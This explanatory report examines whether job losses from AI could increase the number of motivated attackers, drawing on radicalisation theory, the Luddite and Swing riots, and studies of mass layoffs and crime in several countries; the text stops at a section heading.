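# Could job losses from AI increase the number of people who want to carry out attacks?

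## What it means to say the pool of attackers could grow

Artificial intelligence (AI) can affect political and mass violence in two ways. It gives technical help to anyone who asks, including people who may be planning harm. It also does work that employers used to pay people for, and people who lose their living sometimes turn against those they blame. Most research on AI and terrorism concerns the technical help. Job loss raises the separate question of whether more people would want to carry out an attack.

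Displacement here means losing a job, or never getting one, because employers no longer want the work from people. A motivated attacker is a person who wants to carry out a serious attack (terrorism, mass violence or sabotage) and would try if able to. The attacker pool is the number of such people in a population at a given time. The number of attacks in a year is then a product of three terms:

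attacks = M × C × S

M is the size of the attacker pool. C is the share of the pool with the means to carry out an attack. S is the share of those capable people who try within the year and are not stopped. Security agencies use a similar division. The US Department of Homeland Security's *Risk Lexicon* (DHS, 2010) names intent and capability as the two elements analysts commonly consider when estimating the likelihood of a terrorist attack, and it reserves the word "threat" for someone who has both. M × C × S gives the number of attacks, not how much harm each one does. FEMA's *Definition of Risk*, a training page from the US emergency-management agency, covers harm with a separate factor called consequence.

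The capability barrier is the knowledge, skill, money and access that a person needs to carry out an attack, beyond wanting to. Uplift is the amount by which an AI system improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with the other tools that person could have used. Uplift raises C, and job displacement may raise M. The two terms multiply, so raising both has a larger effect than the sum of raising each alone, because people newly motivated to attack also face the lowered barrier.

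Suppose an invented country has 10 million adults, and 2 in every million are motivated attackers, which makes a pool of 20. That is the base rate, meaning how common something is in a population before any risk factor is considered. A tenth of the pool are able to attack, and half of those try and succeed, so the country has one attack a year. Now a tenth of the adults lose their work, and this triples their chance of becoming motivated attackers. Their relative risk, meaning the rate in one group divided by the rate in a comparison group, is 3. The million displaced adults now include 6 motivated attackers instead of 2, so the pool grows to 24. Suppose that uplift also triples the share who are able to attack.

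| | Pool (M) | Able (C) | Try and get through (S) | Attacks a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20 | 10% | 50% | 1.0 |
| Displacement only | 24 | 10% | 50% | 1.2 |
| Uplift only | 20 | 30% | 50% | 3.0 |
| Both | 24 | 30% | 50% | 3.6 |

Separately, the two changes add 0.2 and 2.0 attacks a year. Together they add 2.6, and the extra 0.4 comes from the four new members of the pool, most of whom would have failed under the old barrier. The example also shows that a large relative risk among people who lose their work can produce a much smaller increase in the whole pool. If a share d of the population loses its work and the relative risk is r, the pool grows by a factor of 1 + d(r − 1). If a tenth of the population lost its work, the relative risk would have to reach 11 to double the pool.

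This simple version assumes that newcomers are as able as the people already in the pool, which may be wrong. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, uses a longer product of the same kind and warns that its terms can be correlated, because someone who can do the hard technical part is probably better than average at the rest. Job losses among skilled technical workers would add people with an unusually high C, while losses among people with no relevant training would add many who could become dangerous only with uplift. *Who Should We Fear More*, which models a biological attack as a chain of steps, is relevant to this larger, weaker group. In its model, the likely perpetrator of a long chain is a powerful actor, but as the number of steps falls, weaker actors quickly become the more likely perpetrators because there are so many more of them.

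S can also change, and may fall if police who see more plots watch more closely. Nobody has good values for any of the three terms. *Danger Zone*, a review by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point of more than 60 works on terrorism risk, notes that analysts often use their best guess when they lack data on the likelihood of an attack. The product is more useful for working out which evidence matters than for forecasting.

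### Four routes from lost work to violence

Displacement could raise M in at least four ways, and it matters which, because they point to different people at different times.

Violence takes time and risks prison or death, and a person with a good wage gives up more by choosing it. Economists call this the opportunity cost, and it falls when work is scarce. If this opportunity cost is what drives violence, the likely recruits are people whose legal earnings have dropped furthest, whether or not they are angry, and the danger rises in a slump and fades when hiring resumes. This explanation fits armed groups that pay their members, but it is a poor fit for a lone attacker who expects to die, since lost wages are a small part of what that person gives up. In the political scientist Ethan Bueno de Mesquita's model of recruitment, groups can also choose among more capable volunteers when good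 jobs disappear.

Job loss also leaves people short of money and under strain. The people at risk have dependants to feed and no savings, and the danger is greatest when their last pay or benefits run out. The likely results are theft and outbursts of temper more than planned political attacks. Poverty has not explained terrorism well. *Understanding Political Radicalization* (McCauley and Moskalenko, 2017) traces this negative finding to 1981, when the terrorism scholar Martha Crenshaw pointed out that many terrorists of the 1970s came from middle-class and professional families. Strain may matter more among people who act alone. The paper describes one type of lone attacker with a grievance, weak social ties and often depression, who has little to lose and may be looking for escape. Losing a job could plausibly worsen all of these conditions.

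Loss of standing is a different injury from loss of income. Status loss is a fall in the standing a person has, or believes they have, in the eyes of others. It belongs to a wider idea, relative deprivation, which the political scientist Ted Robert Gurr made the centre of his book *Why Men Rebel* in 1970. Gurr (2011), in *Why Men Rebel Redux*, restates the definition: a perceived gap between the conditions of life to which people believe they have a right and the conditions they think they can get and keep. Young and Leszczynski (2021), in the textbook chapter *Ted Gurr Relative Deprivation*, set out the three ways in which Gurr thought the gap could open:

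- In decremental deprivation, expectations hold still while means fall. An established translator whose clients leave would be a case.
- In aspirational deprivation, expectations rise and means do not.
- In progressive deprivation, both have been rising until means fall behind or suddenly drop. A graduate who trained for a growing profession that then stops hiring comes close to this.

If status is what matters, the people most at risk are those who have fallen furthest below what they expected, even though they may be comfortable in absolute terms. The University of Oslo's *Understanding Violent Extremism* explicitly extends this idea to powerful groups that use violence to defend a privileged position. The timing of the risk depends on when people conclude that their loss of status is lasting and undeserved. They can conclude this before they lose their jobs, and finding a worse job afterwards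 need not change their minds.

The idea still has firm supporters, including Obaidi and Kunst (2025) in *The Role of Relative Deprivation in the Process of Radicalization*, but its weak point is measurement. Hertog, Arellano and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fifty shades of deprivation* that studies of economic deprivation and terrorism contradict one another because researchers define and measure deprivation inconsistently. They separate individual from collective deprivation, objective from subjective, and deprivation at one moment from deprivation over time, which yields eight mechanisms. A dismissed engineer who still earns more than most of the neighbours is deprived on some of these measures but not others. Gurr's theory was also meant to explain protest and rebellion, in which thousands take part, rather than why one person among thousands of equally disappointed people plans a killing.

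Finally, work fills the day and gives many people most of their company. McCauley and Moskalenko call a loss of connection that opens a person to new people and ideas "unfreezing", and they list job loss among its causes, along with bereavement and migration. They treat it as strengthening other motives rather than supplying one. The danger is greatest for people whose friends were mostly from work, and it depends on a violent group or online circle being there to take them in. The psychologist John Horgan, whose work they review, describes a gradual progression from legal activism through small acts of support to violence, so an attack might come long after the job loss.

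Each route from job loss to attacks has a different remedy, which offers a way to tell the routes apart. Cash should relieve a shortage of money even if the person stays out of work. Any job at a decent wage restores the opportunity cost of an attack and fills the day. Restoring lost status takes work of comparable standing or some other source of respect.

### Radical opinion and radical action

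Taken at face value, each of these routes would lead to far more violence than actually occurs. Millions of people lose their jobs in an ordinary year, many of them feel cheated, and almost none attack anyone. McCauley and Moskalenko address this by separating what people think from what they do, which they picture as two pyramids. The opinion pyramid runs from people who do not care about a cause, through those who sympathise with it and those who think violence for it is justified, to those who feel a personal moral duty to take up violence. The action pyramid runs from people who do nothing, through legal activists and people who break the law for the cause, to terrorists who target civilians. People can skip levels on either pyramid, and a high place on one does not imply a high place on the other.

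McCauley and Moskalenko's figures come from research on jihadist terrorism. In polls, at least 5 per cent of Muslims in the United States and Britain said suicide bombing in defence of Islam was often or sometimes justified, which projects to about 50,000 adults in each country. Perhaps hundreds had acted, so McCauley and Moskalenko conclude that 99 per cent of people with radical ideas never do. *Cognitive and behavioral radicalization* (Wolfowicz, Litmanovitz and colleagues, 2021) also puts the share who turn violent below 1 per cent, but it relies on McCauley and Moskalenko for this, so the two figures are hardly independent. Some people also join in violence without first holding radical ideas. They do so out of love for a friend, out of a wish for status or through a series of small steps, and adopt the ideas later or never.

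Surveys of anger about AI therefore cannot measure the attacker pool. Even counting only people at the top of the opinion pyramid, who say they have a duty to fight, would overstate the pool because most of them never attack. It would also miss everyone who would act for reasons other than belief. Lawful protest is not a milder form of terrorism. In *Two-Pyramids Model of Radicalization to Terrorism*, McCauley and Moskalenko (2026) report that questionnaire studies support treating activism and radicalism as separate dimensions, and they recommend promoting non-violent activism as security policy.

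The effect of AI depends a good deal on what holds the 99 per cent back. McCauley and Moskalenko suggest that means and opportunity may explain better than motive who acts. Their example is Humam al-Balawi, who wrote violent jihadist material online for months but took no action until Jordanian intelligence sent him to Pakistan. He then attacked a CIA base across the border in Afghanistan. If many people are like him, a hidden pool of attackers already exists, and uplift from AI would enable them to act. One reason to doubt that such people are common is that crude violence takes hardly any skill, yet nearly all the people who say they approve of violence don't commit even that. This doubt is weaker for attacks that demand real expertise, because lack of skill could be the only thing stopping some people.

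Because so few people act, screening for attackers runs into a base-rate problem. In the invented country, 6 of the million displaced adults are motivated attackers. A test that found all 6 and wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of the others would also flag about 10,000 harmless people. Wolfowicz and colleagues warn that crude checklists of risk factors produce false alarms of this kind and can stigmatise whole communities. Job loss could therefore raise the number of attacks in a country without being a useful sign that any particular person is dangerous.

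### Why a correlation can mislead

Studies that compare attackers with other people have produced conflicting results on unemployment. Wolfowicz and colleagues cite work that found it more common among violent radicals than among non-violent ones or the general population. They also cite a study by the economist Claude Berrebi in which 90 per cent of Palestinian terrorists had full-time work, against 60 per cent of Palestinians generally. Their own review pooled 127 studies from democratic countries and found that social and demographic factors, including employment, tended to have the smallest links with radicalisation. However, the link between unemployment and radical behaviour was significantly larger in European samples. Most of the studies were cross-sectional. They measured everything at one time, so they could not show whether factors such as unemployment came before or after radicalisation.

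It matters whether the job loss came before the turn to violence, because causation can run backwards. A person being drawn into a violent movement may quit work or be dismissed for it, and frequent attacks can drive employers away from a district. Something else, such as mental illness or a criminal record, may lead to job loss and also make violence more likely. Regional averages can also mislead. Even if regions with high unemployment see more attacks, the attackers may all have jobs and may be acting on behalf of neighbours who do not.

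Attacks are also so rare that an increase would be hard to detect. In the invented country, growth of the pool alone raised attacks from 1.0 to 1.2 a year. If attacks arrive at random, it would take about a century of records for a rise of that size to reach two standard deviations above the number expected without it. A study that finds no effect on terrorism may have had too few attacks to detect one.

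A natural experiment is a real event that affects some people and leaves similar people alone, as when one factory closes because its parent company has failed abroad and another like it stays open. Because the workers' own conduct did not cause the closure, reverse causation is not a concern. Researchers can also follow individuals instead of relying on area averages. They subtract the change in offending among workers who kept their jobs from the change over the same years among workers who lost theirs. This estimate depends on the assumption that offending would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the closure.

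Motivated attackers are so rare that they are hard to study even with a clean natural experiment. At the invented rate of 6 per million, 100,000 dismissed workers would include fewer than one. Researchers who use this method therefore tend to study more common offences, such as theft and assault. Anyone who applies their results to terrorism needs a reason to think that similar causes are at work. Wolfowicz and colleagues provide a partial reason. Of the 101 factors they examined, those already known to predict ordinary crime had some of the strongest links with radicalisation.

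## Machine breaking in England, 1811 to 1832

In the early nineteenth century, English workers broke machines on a scale not seen in the country before or since. The Luddites, textile workers in the Midlands and the north, destroyed knitting frames, shearing frames and power looms, mainly in 1811 and 1812. In 1830, farm labourers across the south and east destroyed threshing machines, and landowners and farmers received threats signed by an invented leader, Captain Swing. Machines had clearly taken some of these people's work. Riots were also more common than terrorist attacks, which makes them easier to study. Between 1830 and 1832, about one parish in seven (the smallest unit of local government, often a single village) had at least one riot.

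### The Luddites

The first Luddites were framework knitters around Nottingham, and the modern meaning of the word, someone who dislikes new technology, describes them poorly. They made stockings on frames of a kind that their trade had used for about two centuries. According to Griffin's *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, they complained about low rates of pay, payment in goods instead of cash, and employers who hired people without an apprenticeship. They also objected to wider frames, which produced cheap stockings and let employers replace men with lower-paid women.

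In February 1811 knitters in the village of Arnold broke into workshops, took wires out of the frames and left them in churches, to be held until employers agreed to fair prices. The employers refused, and in March a crowd broke about 60 frames. At Bulwell that November, gunfire killed one attacker, but the others got into a hosier's house. They destroyed the wide frames and the furniture but left the standard frames alone.

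Machines threatened jobs more directly in Yorkshire. Croppers, skilled men who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth by hand, attacked the shearing frames that did the same job. In Lancashire and Cheshire, machine breakers mainly attacked power looms, and their attacks overlapped with food riots and radical politics.

In April 1812 two Luddites died in a gunfight with the soldiers guarding Rawfolds mill in Yorkshire, and the croppers then decided to kill the owners of the large mills. They murdered one, William Horsfall, and tried to murder another. After that they turned to raiding houses for weapons.

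### Captain Swing

Labourers threshed grain by hand through the winter, beating it with a flail to loosen it from its husk. The work supplied up to half of their winter income. A horse-powered threshing machine raised each worker's output about fivefold and a water-powered one tenfold (Caprettini and Voth, 2020, *Rage against the Machines*). Farmers bought few of the early machines, which were expensive and unreliable, but adoption sped up after 1810. By then many labourers had little else to live on. Enclosure had turned common land, where families grazed a cow or a few sheep, into private fields, and parishes had become less generous with poor relief.

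The first recorded attack of 1830 was on 24 August at Wingmore in Kent. A gang of about two dozen had warned local farmers to stop using threshing machines, and broke the machines of those who continued. A court gave the first men it convicted four days in gaol, though the maximum was seven years' transportation (shipment to a penal colony in Australia). Griffin argues that workers elsewhere took the light sentence as a vindication and that this turned a local dispute into a movement.

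Local historians have since counted 3,283 incidents, according to *Captain Swing* (Randall, 2009). They include 1,292 cases of arson, 539 of breaking threshing machines, 284 wage riots, 272 threatening letters and 252 robberies. Some crowds assaulted poor-law officials, but most of the violence was directed at barns, hayricks and machines. Most people rioted where they lived, against farmers they knew. The typical rioter was a man in early adulthood or early middle age, with a good reputation and no criminal record.

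### Did the machines cause the riots?

No census of threshing machines exists, so Caprettini and Voth searched 118,758 issues of 60 regional newspapers, published between 1800 and July 1830, for the words "threshing machine". They found 549 advertisements, either for farms that had a machine or from makers who listed their customers. They added machines mentioned in government farming surveys and compared the combined count with the number of riots in each of 9,674 parishes. The chance of at least one riot was 26.1 per cent in parishes where they found a machine and 13.6 per cent elsewhere.

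This gap does not prove that machines caused riots. Farmers who expected trouble may have avoided buying a machine, which would hide part of the effect. An unmeasured local condition may also have made both machines and riots more likely. Caprettini and Voth therefore needed what economists call an instrument, something that influenced where farmers bought machines but did not affect unrest in any other way.

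They chose soil. Early threshing machines paid only on wheat, and British farmers preferred to grow wheat on light soils because heavy clay was hard to work. Parishes with more clay therefore had less wheat and fewer machines, for reasons of geology that had nothing to do with the mood of the labourers. After adjustment for features such as population density and distance from the first riots, a parish entirely on heavy soil had 0.034 fewer recorded machines than a parish with none, and 0.218 fewer riots. If soil affected riots only through machines, the effect of one machine is the second number divided by the first:

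0.218 ÷ 0.034 ≈ 6.4 extra riots

An effect of 6.4 riots per machine is too high to take literally, because the roughly 600 machines in the data would then account for more riots than took place. The figure is probably inflated because the newspapers missed most machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but advertisements had mentioned a machine in only 36 of them. If the newspapers recorded about one machine in nine, the effect of each machine in use would be closer to 0.7 riots, which is still more than twice the parish average of 0.3.

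The estimate depends on the assumption about soil. Wheat-growing parishes could have been more riotous for another reason, such as a more seasonal demand for labour. Caprettini and Voth checked that heavy-soil parishes resembled the rest in poor relief, occupations, population density and the share of land under cereals. Soil also did not predict unrest before 1830 in their data, though this check is limited because they found only 679 incidents in the seven decades they searched. Even so, soil had no visible connection with riots before threshing machines spread and a strong one afterwards, which is good evidence that the machines were a cause.

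The machines had a smaller measured effect on unemployment. In the winter of 1834, 7.6 per cent of workers were unemployed in parishes with machines and 5.5 per cent elsewhere. Rioters had broken hundreds of machines by then, so the gap may have been wider in 1830. The unemployment figures also leave out people who kept some work but lost their winter earnings from threshing.

### Other work, common land and the spread of riots

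Machines led to fewer riots where displaced labourers could more easily find other work. Caprettini and Voth split the parishes by distance from 15 manufacturing centres and found that the link between machines and riots was a third as strong in the nearer half as in the farther half. They call this result suggestive because the soil instrument was too weak within each half, so they had to rely on simple correlations. Similarly, crowds around Blackburn and Bolton burned spinning jennies in 1768 and 1769, but Griffin reports that resistance soon faded as the growing cotton industry took on the people the jennies had displaced.

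The opportunity-cost explanation predicts this finding, since a labourer who could get a mill job had more to lose from rioting. A shortage of money explains it equally well, because mill wages could buy food. The towns may also have drawn away the young men most likely to riot, which would have reduced rioting in the villages even if people were just as angry. The data cannot distinguish between these possibilities, but they are some evidence against a pure status explanation, since a mill job did little to restore a farm labourer's customary position.

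Access to common land seems to have worked in a similar way. The link between machines and riots was stronger in areas with more enclosure, where families had lost their second source of support. However, in *The Interaction of Structural Factors and Diffusion in Social Unrest*, Aidt and Leon-Ablan (2021) found no direct association between enclosure and the number of riots in a parish. They did find that riots spread more readily into enclosed parishes once there was unrest nearby, so enclosure may have made people more willing to join riots without giving them a reason to start one.

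Aidt and Leon-Ablan measured this spread by relating the number of riots in each parish to the average number within 10 kilometres, which is two or three hours' walk. They estimate that a change in local conditions that produced one extra riot led to another 3.15 in other parishes. Some of this apparent imitation may instead reflect hardships that neighbouring parishes shared, because no census recorded those hardships and the data included only a single snapshot of conditions in each parish. If the estimate is roughly right, most of the violence that followed from a local loss of work happened in other parishes. Leon-Ablan, Aidt and Satchell (2021), in *The Social Dynamics of Collective Action*, found that news of the riots travelled through personal and trade contacts, not through the mass media.

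Many of the rioters, including many who helped the riots spread, were not threshers who had lost work to machines. Riots were more likely to spread from nearby into parishes with more craftsmen, traders and professionals, and shoemakers led roving groups in Kent.

Voth told the American Economic Association that one lesson of the riots is that welfare support for displaced workers matters more as technology destroys more jobs. The study did not test this because too few records of poor relief survive. Modern research on layoffs and income support provides more direct evidence.

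### Machines as a bargaining target

Many historians doubt that machines were the real grievance. The classic statement of this view, *The machine breakers* (Hobsbawm, 1952), describes much of the wrecking as "collective bargaining by riot". Knitters were scattered across dozens of villages and had no strike fund, so they could stop production more easily by breaking the frames, which their employers usually owned, than by staying at home. On this view, the Nottinghamshire Luddites attacked machines because the machines were expensive, much as Wiltshire cloth workers in 1802 burned the hayricks of unpopular employers and cut down their trees.

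Hobsbawm also recognised a second kind of wrecking, aimed at machines that replaced labour, but he thought it weaker and more selective than is popularly believed. Lancashire crowds in 1778–80 spared spinning jennies small enough for a cottage and destroyed the larger ones that suited only factories. Coal miners were known for rioting, but they accepted new techniques that did not change the position of the men at the coalface.

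The Swing riots also give this view some support. Only about a sixth of the incidents involved breaking a threshing machine, and the rioters also demanded higher wages, lower tithes (a levy paid to the church) and better poor relief. About nine in ten of the parishes where people rioted had no recorded threshing machine, although under-recording must explain part of that. In many places farmers had used the machines for decades before anyone attacked one. Griffin notes that the main waves of machine breaking, in 1811, 1816, 1826 and 1830, all came during slumps or financial crises.

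These facts are compatible with Caprettini and Voth's results. A comparison between parishes can explain where riots happened but not why they happened in 1830, because it cancels out causes that affected the whole country at once, such as bad harvests, high prices and news of revolution in France. Machines seem to have made some places more prone to riots, and a general crisis then set off the violence. Hobsbawm's explanation for the delay is that employers mostly brought in machines during good years, when displaced workers could find other work, and distress came later. If AI followed the same pattern, a calm period after the first job losses would be weak evidence that the next recession would be calm too.

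Caprettini and Voth regard threshing machines as an extreme case. The machines removed the main winter income of the largest group of workers in most English counties, and they created no skilled jobs, since horses, women and boys ran them. Later technologies, such as those that replaced telephone operators, affected fewer people and did so more gradually. Unrest caused by technological unemployment has been rare.

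### Troops, trials and the return of the machines

The state sent 12,000 troops against the Luddites, more than Wellington had taken to the Iberian Peninsula in 1808, and in 1812 Parliament made frame breaking punishable by death. After labourers rioted over wages and bread in eastern England in 1816, the authorities hanged five men from around Ely and two from Downham Market. In 1822 labourers in the same region were breaking threshing machines again.

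Punishment was heaviest after the Swing riots. By December 1830 the authorities had made more than 2,000 arrests. Courts passed 252 death sentences, and the government carried out 19 of them and transported 481 people to Australia. Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, whose 1969 book shaped later research on the riots, concluded that no other protest movement of the kind had been punished so severely. It is less certain whether the threat of force prevented riots. Aidt and Leon-Ablan found that riots spread more easily into parishes far from an army garrison, but also into parishes close to a police force.

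Machine breaking sometimes delayed the adoption of new machines. Griffin reports that riots in Somerset in 1776 and 1781 delayed the widespread use of spinning jennies there until the late 1780s, and that most Wiltshire clothiers put off using new finishing machines for several years after the attacks of 1802. The factories of Lancashire and Yorkshire, by contrast, survived the Luddites. Hobsbawm judged the farm labourers the most successful machine breakers, because threshing machines did not return on anything like their former scale. He could not tell how much the rioters had caused this, since many farmers had never much wanted the machines. Some farmers left them outside for the crowd to break, and magistrates in many places advised farmers to give them up.

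### From crowds to lone attackers

That sympathy is one reason to be careful about applying this history to terrorism. Nobody in Nottinghamshire informed on a Luddite, although many small employers must have known who was breaking their frames. Crowds had the protection of their numbers and neighbours, and they made demands that employers could grant. A lone attacker usually has neither that protection nor a demand that the victims could meet, and a person planning mass murder is not bargaining at all. Opponents of a data centre today may be closer to the Luddites, because they may want something that a local council can grant.

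The riots that Caprettini and Voth explain were also common, occurring in 14 per cent of parishes, and each drew in people who would never have acted alone. Motivated attackers may number only a few per million people. A cause that doubles the chance of a riot could have a much larger or much smaller effect on the number of such attackers, and the parish data do not narrow that range.

Arson is the closest parallel to a lone attack, because one person could set fire to a rick at night without skill or the help of a crowd. There were more than twice as many recorded fires as attacks on threshing machines, and arson became the characteristic form of rural protest after the trials ended open revolt. Suppressing the crowds therefore did not remove the motive, and some people continued to act on it in secret. We cannot tell from the records whether any of them would have killed on a large scale,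 because a farm labourer in 1830 had no means of doing so.

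## Mass layoffs and crime in Brazil and Europe

The records of the Swing riots show how many machines and riots a parish had, but not whether the rioters were the men who had lost their winter work. Researchers can now use registers of jobs and court cases to follow the same man before and after a layoff. *The Effect of Job Loss and Unemployment Insurance on Crime in Brazil* (Britto, Pinotti and Sampaio, 2022) does this for a country with one of the highest homicide rates in the world.

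Three economists linked three sets of records on Brazilian men: a register of every formal job, the criminal cases filed between 2009 and 2017, and the registers of unemployment benefits and other welfare payments. Court records identify defendants by name, so the economists kept only men whose full name was unique in the country. Brazilians usually have several surnames, and about half of adults have a unique full name. The economists had to leave out sexual offences and domestic violence because judges often seal those cases.

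Britto and colleagues used mass layoffs as a natural experiment, defining them as cases where a firm with at least 15 workers dismissed a third or more of them within a year. They paired each man who lost his job between 2012 and 2014 with a man of the same age, pay band, length of service, industry and state, whose firm had no mass layoff, and compared how prosecutions changed in the two groups. The laid-off men already had a higher prosecution rate before the layoff, but the gap was steady in those years and widened immediately afterwards.

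### How much crime rose in Brazil

The yearly chance of prosecution rose by 23 per cent and stayed higher for all four years the researchers could follow. The percentages look large partly because the starting rates were low.

| Type of offence | Men prosecuted per 10,000 in the year before layoff | Extra per 10,000 in each year after | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 52 | 12 | 23% |
| Economic (such as theft, robbery, drug dealing, fraud) | 14 | 6 | 43% |
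| Violent (assault, homicide, kidnapping, threats) | 15 | 2.5 | 17% |
| Other | 18 | 3.2 | 18% |

For every 10,000 men laid off, about 12 more a year faced prosecution, two or three of them for violence. The true numbers must be higher, because nearly half of the court cases didn't name the defendant and many crimes never reach a court. Adjusting for the missing names would roughly double the absolute figures but would not change the percentages.

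Homicide prosecutions of laid-off men rose by 32 per cent after they lost their jobs. The *Supplement to "The Effect of Job Loss and Unemployment Insurance on Crime in Brazil"* (2022) puts homicide at 3.9 per cent of all prosecutions. If that share held among the laid-off men, about 20 in every 100,000 faced a homicide charge in the year before the layoff, and job loss added another 6 or so a year. Some of these killings probably happened during robberies or drug deals, but prosecutions for homicide alone also rose, by 28 per cent.

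Britto and colleagues used a machine-learning method to find which men responded most to losing their jobs. It predicted some increase in crime for 98 per cent of them, but the increase ranged from about 7 per cent in the least affected tenth to 68 per cent in the most affected. Age and length of service mattered most. The more affected half were on average 29 years old with 13 months in the job, while the rest were on average 33 years old with 24 months in the job. Education made no difference and earnings hardly any, and the effect was similar in violent and peaceful cities.

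This pattern doesn't fit well with the idea that losing status drives people to crime. Someone who has held a job for ten years usually has more status to lose than someone who has held it for one, and a well-paid man has more to lose than a poorly paid one. A shortage of money fits better, because young and short-service workers have less savings and receive less severance pay. The evidence is only suggestive, though, since these workers differ from others in many ways and were more likely to be prosecuted even before the layoff.

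Prosecutions also rose among sons living with a laid-off parent, by 18 per cent, from 106 to 125 per 10,000 a year. These sons were 22 on average, and their own employment had not changed. The estimate is only just distinguishable from zero, and it comes from a welfare register that mainly covers poorer households. There was no clear effect on the brothers or male partners of laid-off workers.

Men in Brazil who lost their jobs in larger layoffs were not noticeably more likely to offend than those who lost them in smaller ones. They seem to have acted separately, with little sign that laid-off workmates drew one another into crime. In the Swing riots, by contrast, one riot seems to have led to about three more elsewhere.

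### Unemployment benefits and the 16-month rule

Brazil's benefit rules made a second natural experiment possible. Workers dismissed without cause can draw three to five months of unemployment insurance, which replaces about 80 per cent of their pay. They can claim again only if they are dismissed at least 16 months after the layoff that led to their last claim. A man who lost a job in mid-January 2010 and drew benefits could therefore claim again if his next employer dismissed him in late May 2011, but not if it dismissed him in early May. Men dismissed just before and just after the cutoff should be alike in everything except the benefits, and economists call a comparison between them a regression discontinuity.

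Britto and colleagues compared about 271,000 men dismissed within 60 days of their eligibility cut-off for unemployment benefits. Men on either side of the cut-off had similar prosecution rates before they lost their jobs. In the six months afterwards, 37 in 10,000 of those who just missed out on benefits were prosecuted, against about 29 in 10,000 of those who just qualified. This 21 per cent reduction was roughly enough to cancel the effect of the layoff on prosecutions, but it disappeared when the benefits ended.

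This estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a fall of 44 per cent to a rise of about 2 per cent. Nearly all of the measured fall came from men under 30. The end of the payments provides further evidence. Britto and colleagues matched 3.2 million benefit claimants to similar men in work. Among men who had used up all five months of benefits, arrests in the act of committing a crime rose by 36 per cent as soon as the payments stopped.

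Lack of money seems to explain these results best. Men who qualified for benefits worked 39 per cent fewer months in the first half-year than men who did not, yet they offended less, so free time does not explain the results. Opportunity cost is also a poor explanation, because benefits stopped when a man took a formal job but continued if the police arrested him, which gave him no additional reason to avoid crime. The most direct effect of benefits was to provide cash. The results for sons also fit this explanation, because their own job prospects had not worsened but their households had less money.

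The need for money cannot explain the whole increase in crime, because offences that earn nothing also rose. Prosecutions rose by 44 per cent for failure to obey and by 12 per cent for traffic offences. Britto and colleagues attribute this to psychological stress, which they could not measure directly. Cash may also relieve stress, particularly stress over unpaid bills, so the benefit test cannot fully separate stress from the need for money.

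### Norway, Denmark and Washington State

If lack of money were the main reason layoffs lead to crime, the effect should be smaller in Norway, where benefits typically replaced two-thirds of earnings for two or three years. *Job Displacement and Crime* (Rege, Skardhamar and colleagues) followed 361,385 Norwegian men aged 18 to 40 who had been in their jobs for at least two years. About 84,000 of them left their workplace during a mass layoff. Criminal charges against these men rose by about 20 per cent, or 38 per 10,000 men, in the year of the layoff, and the effect then weakened. Nearly half of all charges were for serious traffic offences.

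Generous benefits did not remove the effect on theft. Property crime rose by about 60 per cent, although only from 10 to about 15 men per 10,000. Violent crime rose by about 20 per cent, from a base of 22 per 10,000. *The effect of plant closure on crime*, an earlier discussion paper from Statistics Norway, found that charges rose by 14 per cent among unmarried men under 40 whose plants had closed. It found no effect on property crime, perhaps because the closures had hardly reduced the men's later earnings. Earnings did fall in the study by Rege and colleagues, so together the two results support the link between lost income and theft.

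Norwegian records also give the date of each offence, which allowed Rege and colleagues to test the role of free time. If idle hours lead to crime, offences should rise more on weekdays than at weekends. Traffic, drink and drug offences did. Property crime rose equally on weekdays and weekends, and violence showed little difference between them. These results are compatible with those from Brazil, where benefits may have left men with more idle time but still reduced crime overall because the money mattered more.

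In Norway, violence by the laid-off men had already risen by about 22 per cent in the year before they left their jobs. Employers usually had to give three months' notice, and many workers may have expected the layoff even earlier. The men still had their full pay and no extra free time, so fear of losing the job is a plausible cause. Trouble with the police could also have led firms to dismiss some of the men. When Rege and colleagues excluded everyone charged in the year before the layoff, their estimate for all crime in the layoff year shrank by about a fifth, but they still could not rule out this explanation.

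Evidence from Denmark gives more reason to doubt that unemployment benefits reduce crime after layoffs. *Relationship between job displacement and crime*, by Bennett and Ouazad, describes their study of long-serving workers who lost their jobs in the early 1990s, which used registers covering the whole Danish population. According to Britto and colleagues, the study found that unemployment benefits had no effect on crime, at least when claimants did not have to train or look for work in return. Savings may explain the difference from Brazil. Long-serving Danish workers probably had some money to fall back on, and benefits made no clear difference to Brazilian men aged 30 and over either.

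The Brazilian data leave out domestic violence, a serious gap because a man who has lost his job may spend more time at home. *The Effects of Job Loss on Crime* (Rose, 2018) covers it in a study of former offenders in Washington State. Domestic violence and property crime both rose sharply after a layoff and stayed high for up to two years. Higher benefits reduced reoffending, which Rose interprets as evidence that economic incentives matter. However, people with a criminal record may respond more strongly than other workers.

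Even a well-established effect on individuals can add little to a country's total crime. Rege and colleagues calculated that if a tenth of Norway's male workers under 40 lost their jobs each year, recent layoffs would account for about 800 of the 84,000 people charged in 2010, or about 1 per cent.

### Right-wing crime in the German states

None of these studies isolates political crime, but *Unemployment and Right-wing Extremist Crime*, by Zweimüller, Falk and Kuhn, compares unemployment with recorded right-wing crime in the German states. It found more such crime when unemployment was high. Eastern states had far more of it than western ones, and differences in unemployment accounted for most of that gap.

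The finding covers many kinds of offence. German police registered more than 41,000 right-wing extremist crimes between 1996 and 1999, of which 6.8 per cent, or about 2,800, were violent. Much of the rest was propaganda, such as displaying banned Nazi symbols. A relationship between unemployment and the total may therefore not hold for attacks on people, and it is even less certain to hold for planned killings.

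The study also relies on regional averages, which don't show whether the offenders themselves had jobs. After four decades under different governments, East and West Germany differed in many ways besides unemployment, and some of those differences may have contributed to the gap in right-wing crime.

Brazil's national figures differ greatly from what studies of individuals would predict. Between 1991 and 2017 the share of Brazilian men in work fell from 78 to 66 per cent, and the homicide rate rose by 62 per cent. If each of the additional 12 in every 100 men without work had become 32 per cent more likely to kill, in line with the layoff estimate, homicides would have risen by only about 4 per cent. Either other causes produced most of the increase, or high unemployment also made people who had not lost a job more violent.

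Both explanations are possible for Germany too. The second is more plausible for political crime than for theft, because a person with a secure job can still be angry that a local factory closed and blame immigrants for it. If the second explanation is right, a study that follows only laid-off workers would miss part of the effect on political violence.

### What layoff studies can tell us about terrorism

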